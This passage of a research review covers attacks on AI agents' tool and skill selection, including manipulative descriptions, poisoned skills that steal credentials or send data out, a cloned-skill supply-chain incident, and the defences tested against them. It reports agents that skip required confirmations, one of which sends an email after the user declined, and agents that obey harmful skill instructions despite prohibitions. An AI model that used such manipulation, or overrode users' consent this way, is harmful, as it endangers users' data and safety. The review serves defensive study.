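These percentages also depend on the number of competing tools. A copy chosen over the original 77.6% of the time is about 3.5 times as likely to be chosen as the original. If it kept that advantage over each of four competing tools, it would be chosen just under half the time.

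Shi and colleagues designed **ToolHijacker** for an attacker who knows the general task, such as checking the weather, but cannot see users' requests or test the target system. They added one malicious tool at a time to a library of 199 tools or one of 9,650. For each request, a search shortlisted five tools, and the model had to choose exactly one. Across eight models, the main version of the attack succeeded for 78% to nearly 100% of requests. Crude commands in a tool's description succeeded much less often, partly because they didn't resemble the request and so seldom reached the shortlist. The test covered only seven tasks per library, each phrased in 100 ways, so it gives better evidence about different phrasings than about different tasks.

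ToolTweak, by Sneh and colleagues, treats the attacker as an ordinary provider who wants more business. The provider can see its rivals' descriptions, a sample of requests and its own share of calls, and can keep revising its entry. The study shuffled the order of the tools to remove position effects.

| Model | Original description | ToolTweak | Fixed promotional text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
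| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

For the last column, the researchers added the same few promotional sentences to every target tool's description. This did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, so an attacker may not need a sophisticated method. The ToolTweak figures are also slightly inflated, because they are the best result from up to ten revisions.

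In a separate check, a model treated two identical tools very differently when one name ended in "1" and the other in "2". This could complicate any comparison between skills with names like `checkpoint` and `checkpoint-2`.

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha and colleagues gave an agent called Hermes two skills that did the same thing. One description had an extra sentence that exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, said that its developers actively maintained it, or vouched for its safety. Each of four models, including GPT-5, made 2,000 choices. All four kinds of sentence made the agent more likely to choose the skill, and exaggerating its abilities and urging the agent to use it worked best. Because every added sentence promoted the skill, the test can't show how much of the effect came from the description being longer.

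The same study tested search separately. A short addition to the skill file put the altered skill in the top ten for 80% of searches, but it competed with only 20 other skills, so chance alone would put it there almost half the time. Stronger evidence is that it reached the top three in 56% of searches, compared with about 14% by chance. Multiplying the 80% by the 77.6% would not give a success rate for the whole attack, because the test that produced the 77.6% compared only two skills and the agent never saw the search results.

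In a simulation of ClawHub's ranking, which also rewards downloads, altered versions of newly published skills won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later. Popularity can apparently offset some of the effect of wording, at least until the attacker's skill becomes popular too.

**MetaCascade.** Wen and colleagues ran the most complete test. They altered copies of 1,540 skills from four collections totaling 102,368 skills, then tried them on 7,690 tasks they had not used to prepare the attack. The agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, both ran GPT-5.4. An attack counted as successful only if the altered skill appeared among the first five search results and the agent then chose it.

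The search ranked the altered skill first for 49.8% of tasks, but the attack succeeded for 74.2%. So in at least 24% of tasks, the agent chose the altered skill over one that the search had ranked higher, even though it could see the rankings. The same descriptions worked on four other models, with success rates between 60% and 86% depending on the model, agent and collection.

The main results don't show how often an unaltered copy would have won. It would sometimes have won anyway, because each task suited the copied skill. Three of the attacks that Wen and colleagues used for comparison aim mainly to cause harm after the agent has loaded a skill, and they still succeeded 27% to 39% of the time. The manipulated wording therefore probably added closer to 35 to 47 points than 74.

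### What the defences achieved

None of the defences in these studies reliably stopped the manipulation. This table gives averages over the six models in *ToolTweak* and over the four collections and two agents in *MetaCascade*:

| Defence | Attack | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting descriptions neutrally | Fixed promotional text | 65% | 27% |
| Rewriting descriptions neutrally | ToolTweak | 56% | 39% |
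| Rewriting descriptions neutrally | ToolTweak, adapted to the defence | 56% | 49% |
| Reranking with SkillRouter | MetaCascade | 74% | 67% |
| Reranking with SkillResolve | MetaCascade | 74% | 64% |
| Scanning with SkillSieve | MetaCascade | 74% | 67% |
| Scanning with SkillScan | MetaCascade | 74% | 55% |

Neutral rewriting, in which a model removes subjective language from every description before the agent sees it, came closest to working. It brought the selection rate of a tool with the fixed promotional text most of the way back to 20%, an equal share. It worked less well against ToolTweak, perhaps because ToolTweak also changes the tool's name, which the defence leaves alone, and presents some of its biased claims as fact. Rewriting could also hurt honest authors by removing a sentence that helps the agent tell two tools apart.

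The altered skills in *MetaCascade* were harder for the rerankers and scanners to catch because, apart from their names and descriptions, they were ordinary skills that suited the task. A reranker that reads the instructions could reasonably rank such a skill highly, and a scanner looking for harmful instructions may find none.

Detecting the manipulated descriptions by their style did not work well either. Some filters look for unnatural writing using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. ToolTweak's descriptions had, if anything, lower perplexity than the human-written ones, and the two sets overlapped too much for a simple threshold to separate them. The manipulated descriptions were usually much longer, so Sneh and colleagues suggest combining length with perplexity, but they did not test such a filter.

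Shi and colleagues tried three detectors on the ToolHijacker attack. With seven malicious tools in each library, no detector caught more than three. They also tested two models trained to ignore instructions hidden in data, and the attack still succeeded for at least 87% of requests. They attribute this to the tMalicious tools' descriptions, which read like normal accounts of what a tool does and contain no obviously misplaced command.

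Saha and colleagues found that rewording or rearranging a skill file could get harmful skills past a simulated registry check. They recommend that registries review whole files and show why a skill was ranked or approved, but they did not test either measure.

Most of these defences give the agent no new information about which entry is better. Choosing at random among suitable tools at least limits how much a tool can gain from its wording. With five suitable tools, a manipulated one would receive about 20% of the calls, however persuasive its description. But an attacker who published a second entry would have two of the six tools and receive a third of the calls. Blankenstein and colleagues did not test their method against attacks.

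### How close the tests are to real use

Most of these experiments give wording as much influence as possible by comparing skills that are identical apart from one sentence. In ordinary use, one skill may be much more suitable, and the agent may already know it from earlier work. BFCL and similar benchmarks show that models usually choose the right tool when only one fits, so results for equivalent tools don't mean that a promotional sentence can make an agent use a calendar tool to check the weather.

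The agents also had little freedom to decline to pick a tool or skill. In ToolHijacker, the model had to pick one of five tools, and the paired-skill test asked the agent to choose between two skills that both suited the task. An agent with a real task often loads no skill, which would lower the selection rate for all skills, including an attacker's.

How the attacker's entry reaches the agent matters even more. In *MetaCascade*, the agent searches an open collection that anyone can add a skill to. A Claude Code user who has installed only their own team's skills doesn't face that threat. Someone who installs skills from a registry might, but then a person makes the first choice and may check the author, reviews or download count. None of the four studies tested how well people resist the same wording.

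However, the attacks can be cheap and practical. *MetaCascade* used about 33 calls to a small model per skill and limited each skill's name and description to a combined 1,290 characters. That is within the 1,536 characters Claude Code allows for each description, so truncation would not necessarily protect a user.

Many of the models tested are old. ToolHijacker's newest targets were from 2024, and the models in *BiasBusters* and *ToolTweak* date from 2025 or earlier. The exact rates will change with each model, but the weakness has lasted through several generations. *MetaCascade* succeeded against GPT-5.4 and other models from 2026, and in *ToolTweak* the older Llama 3.1 resisted better than DeepSeek or GPT-OSS.

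### Persuasion, deception and fair competition

Good description writing is hard to separate from manipulation. Standard advice is to match the words that users type, which is also how an attacker gets onto a shortlist. Anthropic recommends making descriptions somewhat "pushy", while Saha and colleagues count directive language as a form of manipulation. The sentence "use this whenever the user wants minutes" could appear in an honest description or a manipulative one.

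A provider that says its tool has 100,000 users when it has 50 is lying, and a registry could check the number. Copying another tool's name is also deceptive. Gemini, acting as the attacker in *ToolTweak*, tried this when it could not raise its tool's share of selections any other way, but the system rejected duplicate names. A claim to be the best tool for a job is harder to judge, because it may be sincere and a registry has no simple way to verify it.

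The writer's goal separates legitimate rewriting from manipulation better than the style of the description does. When Zhou and colleagues used a model to rewrite descriptions at Microsoft, their score fell if a skill attracted requests that belonged to another. ToolTweak measures only how often the model chooses the tool, so taking a request from a better tool counts as success. Both methods revise a description based on the agent's choices, and a provider could switch from one to the other just by changing what it measures.

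This affects honest businesses even if no tool does anything harmful. Many providers charge per call, so in the invented weather example, the service with 60% of the calls would earn twelve times as much as one with 5% at the same price. Many models share the same preferences, so a provider that loses out with one model may lose out with most of them. Its easiest response would be to write a more insistent description, which wouldn't improve its forecasts.

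Equal shares would not necessarily be fair either, since they would not reward a provider for being faster or more accurate. A marketplace could instead measure price, speed and error rates itself and give those figures to the agent. Providers would then have a reason to improve their service, although the agent would still need to give the figures more weight than the providers' promotional claims.

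## What a wrong activation can do, and what limits the damage

Once an agent chooses an attacker's skill, the skill can cause harm only if the agent follows its instructions and the framework allows it to. Accidents with non-malicious skills happen through the same steps, so these steps also matter to people who never install skills from strangers.

### From activation to harm

Suppose an office installs a public skill called `board-minutes`, which includes an instruction to email the finished minutes to an outside address "for archiving".

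1. The skill's description is in the model's context from the start of the session, so it can influence the agent before the agent loads anything.
2. A user asks for minutes. The agent loads the skill, and its full text joins the conversation as guidance for the job.
3. The agent writes the minutes and sends them from the user's own email account. To the mail server, this is an ordinary message from somebody who is logged in.
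4. A document that may list the directors' salaries is now outside the company.

A model can be suspicious of an instruction in a web page or an email, because that text is supposed to be information. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that a skill consists entirely of instructions, so defences that separate instructions from data help much less. A skill's description is also little help in spotting a bad instruction. Li and colleagues note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that nothing in the format ties the description to what the instructions do.

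The third step determines how bad the result can be. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to, because the skill has the same authority as the agent.

### Harm without an attacker

A missed activation can do harm when the skill contains a safety procedure, such as the rule about pay in `meeting-minutes` or the ban on commits in `checkpoint`. The studies of missed and substituted skills counted only unmet requirements and failed tasks, so they don't estimate how often a missed activation does harm.

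A non-malicious skill can also do harm when it does not suit the request. A skill for deploying a website might work as designed and still publish a half-finished page if the agent loads it when the user only wanted a preview.

Even when an agent chooses a suitable skill, it may break that skill's safety rules. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 402 skills from OpenClaw's registry. Each skill states safety rules, can change or delete something, and handles sensitive material such as passwords or payments. They looked for requests from well-meaning users that would lead an agent to break the rules. The agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a sandbox, where actions such as sending an email had no real effect.

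They turned each rule into a forbidden path with a source, a sink and a gate. For the rule "deletions require confirmation", the source is the user's request, the sink is the deletion and the gate is the confirmation. The agent has broken the rule if the record of a run leads from source to sink without passing the gate. A model wrote the requests, and the system kept varying the ones that came closest to a violation, for up to 50 rounds per skill.

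This search found violations in 120 of the 402 skills (29.9%). One smart-home skill had a rule to confirm with the user before locking or unlocking any door, but when asked to "Unlock the front door", the agent did so immediately. Only a person at a keyboard could answer the confirmation prompt in the skill's script, and the script treated a missing answer as consent. The skill also offered a second way to control locks that skipped the check, and the agent used that one.

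In another case, the agent showed a summary of an email and asked for approval. The simulated user replied, "I'm not going to generate that content," which is an odd reply for a real user but clearly not approval. The agent sent the email anyway, on the grounds that the user had already consented by supplying the subject and text.

The 29.9% is not the share of skills that fail in everyday use. The researchers picked these skills from 13,433 because they had rules to break, then searched hard for failures and looked at the worst of three runs. In a sample of 50 skills, the full search found violations in 17, while only rephrasing requests found them in 8. Some requests included statements such as "I'm the owner, just delete it", which many people would accept as confirmation. The researchers reported previously unknown problems in 26 skills, and maintainers or the platform had confirmed three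 by the time they submitted the paper.

A careful reader would have missed many of these flaws. In 46 of the 120 skills, Claude Opus 4.6 rated every safety rule as well written. Common faults included rules that never define "confirm", rules that cover some dangerous operations but not others, and warnings placed so late in the file that the agent acted before reaching them.

### How often agents follow harmful instructions

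Skill-Inject tests what happens when somebody adds a harmful instruction to an otherwise ordinary skill. It uses 23 skills and 202 combinations of instruction and task. In 76 combinations, the instruction is plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files. In the other 126, whether the instruction is harmful depends on the context. For example, backing up every presentation to an outside server is sensible if the company runs the server, but otherwise it amounts to theft.

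When the system prompt didn't specify whether the action was allowed, agents carried out between 41% and 79% of the context-dependent instructions, depending on the model. The range for plainly harmful instructions was wider, from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

Schmotz and colleagues then added a sentence to the skill's description as well. These are averages for three models:

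| What the system prompt said about the action | Carried out, instruction in the skill's body | Carried out, with a sentence in the description too | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.8% | 64.5% | 17.7 |
| Prohibited | 26.1% | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Permitted | 43.1% | 50.1% | 7.0 |
| Average | 38.7% | 52.8% | 14.1 |

The table gives the average effect as 14.1 points, but the paper's text gives 10.6. The table's figure is more reliable because it matches the rows. Neither average is a good measure of harm, because carrying out a permitted action is correct behaviour. The first two rows show the danger more clearly, since agents given the extra sentence broke an explicit prohibition almost as often as they had carried out the action with no prohibition.

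The harmful instruction was in the skill's body in every run, so the test does not show what a description could do alone. The extra sentence may also have worked partly by making the agent more likely to open the skill.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tampering. It has 155 cases, built from 47 SkillsBench tasks, in which the user's request is harmless but a skill or the material around it is harmful. That material includes scripts, reference documents and the agent's saved notes. A program then checks whether the agent took the unsafe action that the case was designed to cause.

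Agents did so in 15.5% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and in 50.3% with GLM-5.1 in Codex. GLM-5.1's rate was lower in Claude Code (33.5%), while MiniMax-M2.7's was about the same in both frameworks. Misleading documents and examples worked far more often (59% on average) than tampering with the software that runs the agent's code (19%).

Task completion is also a poor indicator of whether an agent acted safely. GPT-5.5 in Codex completed more tasks than any other combination (42.6%) but took the unsafe action in 41.8% of cases. Some runs that completed the whole task also included the unsafe action.

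All these rates apply once the harmful text is on the agent's machine. They don't show how often that happens, and newer models are now available.

### Malicious skills in public registries

The best-documented case is a set of cloned skills on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel. In July 2026, somebody copied the skills of an AI tool called Paperclip and published them under a very similar name. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened:

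- On 5 July, the copies first appeared on the registry. Their text was identical to the originals and harmless.
- On 11 July, the attacker added instructions that led agents to download and run a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The skills were among the registry's trending entries that day.
- On 2 August, after Zenity Labs reported them, Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours.

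By then, the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of skills. That total is not a count of victims, because it counts installs rather than people, combines several skills from the same source, and includes some installs from before the skills contained harmful instructions. An installed skill also did nothing until an agent used it. The harmful instructions were in a setup guide, which the agent read only when it had to install or start Paperclip.

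When Zenity Labs ran the skills in a contained environment, the program collected credentials. But Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost anything. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity Labs is also part of a company that sells security for agents.

The same attacker published two ordinary packages with similar malware on PyPI, the main registry for Python. Outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills lasted three weeks.

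One reason may be that a malicious skill often contains no program to detect. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to its malware-scanning service. VirusTotal classed 6,637 of them as malicious and reports that in 62% of those, the harmful part was written entirely in everyday language. One skill for sending sales emails contained an instruction to copy every message and the user's research spreadsheet to an outside address. Another would have made the agent report zero malaria cases in Nigeria whatever the data showed. VirusTotal analysed the files and does not report whether anyone used these two skills.

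The 6,637 are 18.5% of the skills submitted, not of the skills in any registry. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and classed just over 3,000 as malicious, or about one in 300, and another 25,000 or so as suspicious. Both figures come from security companies, which may define "malicious" differently. ESET's figure is probably the closer guide for somebody browsing a large registry, but popular skills matter more than the average one. Zenity (2026) says that a different malicious skill collected more than 250,000 installs over several months and became one of a leading registry's 150 most popular.

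### What each safeguard covers

Most safeguards help with some of these problems and not others:

| Safeguard | Missed safety procedure | Honest but unsuitable skill | Malicious skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user can start the skill | Can make it worse | Prevents unprompted use | Prevents unprompted use |
| Rule or hook that blocks an action | Helps | Helps | Helps if the action is one it covers |
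| Approval of each risky action | Helps | Helps | Helps if the user notices |
| Isolation | Helps little | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Provenance check | No help | No help | Catches altered files |
| Scanner | No help | Helps little | Catches some |
| Log of skills used | Shows that no skill ran | Shows which skill ran | Shows who was exposed |

**User-only invocation** keeps the agent from starting a skill by mistake. In Claude Code, it also hides the description from the model, which should remove the effect that Skill-Inject measured. But a skill that contains a safety procedure then runs only if the user remembers to start it. An attacker will leave the restriction out of the skill's header, so users have to apply it in their own settings for skills from other people. Even then, an agent exploring the folder might read the skill file, as Opus 5 often did with skills missing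 from its list.

**Permission rules and hooks** apply whichever skill the agent loads. In the minutes example, a rule against emailing outside addresses would stop the leak even if nobody recognised the skill as malicious. Like the hook that blocks commits, the rule would also stop some actions the user wants.

Permission rules can't stop harm that looks like normal work. They wouldn't catch a false malaria figure, because the agent is supposed to write figures. Jin and colleagues tried runtime guardrails in Claude Code on 60 of their cases. The guardrails blocked several risky tool calls but did not lower the overall rate of successful attacks. In Codex, a written safety policy lowered that rate, but the agent then completed fewer tasks.

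Approval prompts are reliable only if the framework enforces them. The smart-lock and email skills both had instructions to ask first, but the actions went ahead without consent. A framework can instead hold the tool call until the user clicks a button, so approval doesn't depend on how the model interprets an instruction.

The timing of the prompt matters too. Gemini CLI prompts the user before it activates a skill, when the user has little to judge by beyond the skill's name and description. A prompt just before the agent sends an email can show the recipient and the attachment, which is what the user needs to know. But people who see dozens of prompts a day may stop reading them, and nobody is there to answer when an agent runs overnight.

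**Isolation** means running the agent in a separate environment that has only the files, accounts and network access it needs. The program in the Paperclip attack checked up to 127 places on a Mac or Linux computer for passwords and keys. In a container with none of these, it would have found very little. But isolation can't protect what the job requires. An agent that writes and sends board minutes needs both the transcript and an email account, which are enough for the leak.

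**Provenance checks** confirm who published a skill and whether anyone has altered it since. Badhe and Tiwari (2026) argue in *Agent Skill Security* that such checks can verify a package but not what its text will lead an agent to do. For example, the attacker was the publisher of the cloned Paperclip skills, so a valid signature would have proved only that the attacker had signed them. Comparing the publisher's name with the original project's would have helped more.

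Provenance checks also need to continue after installation. A review on 5 July would have found nothing wrong with the text of those skills. Keeping the reviewed version and approving each update separately would have blocked the instructions added on 11 July, but this doesn't help if a skill fetches new instructions from the internet while it runs.

**Scanners** can check far more skills than people can, but they approve some harmful skills and reject some honest ones. When Schmotz and colleagues asked several models to screen skills, the models approved 88% to 99% of the clean ones, and most models caught most of the harmful instructions. In a large registry, however, even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. With ESET's numbers, a scanner that caught every malicious skill and wrongly rejected 1% of honest ones would flag about 3,000 malicious skills and 9,000 honest ones,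 so three of every four alarms would be false. If it wrongly rejected 12%, the highest rate in that test, there would be about 36 false alarms for each real one. These estimates are rough because the test used a small set of skills.

The models also used context poorly. Most still rejected a skill when a policy authorised the suspicious-looking action.

Reported detection rates can also be too high. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports that two of its detectors flagged every skill in a set confirmed as malicious. *Technical Report* (2026) covers the same two registries and seems to use the same set. It explains that researchers found its 76 malicious skills by manually checking those a scanner had flagged, so a malicious skill that the scanner missed could not have entered the set.

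Other sources offer some evidence that scanners miss bad skills. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the security firm AIR got a fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by its own count, reached 26,000 agents. The skill was harmless, so the scanners may have been right about the files they checked. ESET adds that registry checks through VirusTotal depend on many separate scanning engines, few of which can analyse skills yet.

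A different kind of scanner runs the skill instead of reading it. Zenity's free service gives a live agent the skill in a sandbox, along with fake passwords and files, and records what the agent does. This can reveal behaviour that the text doesn't show, but only if the test triggers it. An agent that was never asked to set up Paperclip during the test might not have opened the harmful guide.

**Logs** can reveal an exposure but not prevent it. Without them, a user may never find out, because agents seldom mention which skill they used. After the Paperclip attack, Zenity Labs advised people to check whether any agent had used the skills and to search network records for contact with the attacker's servers. It said to treat the whole machine as compromised if the malicious program had run, and to replace every password and key the agent could reach if they couldn't rule out that it had.

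For this, a log needs to record the skill's version or a fingerprint of its files, as well as its name. The Paperclip copies kept the same names when they became malicious on 11 July, so the name alone might not show which text the agent had read. The log should also include the files the agent opened directly and the actions that followed. Otherwise it could show that a skill loaded but not whether the agent carried out the harmful instruction.
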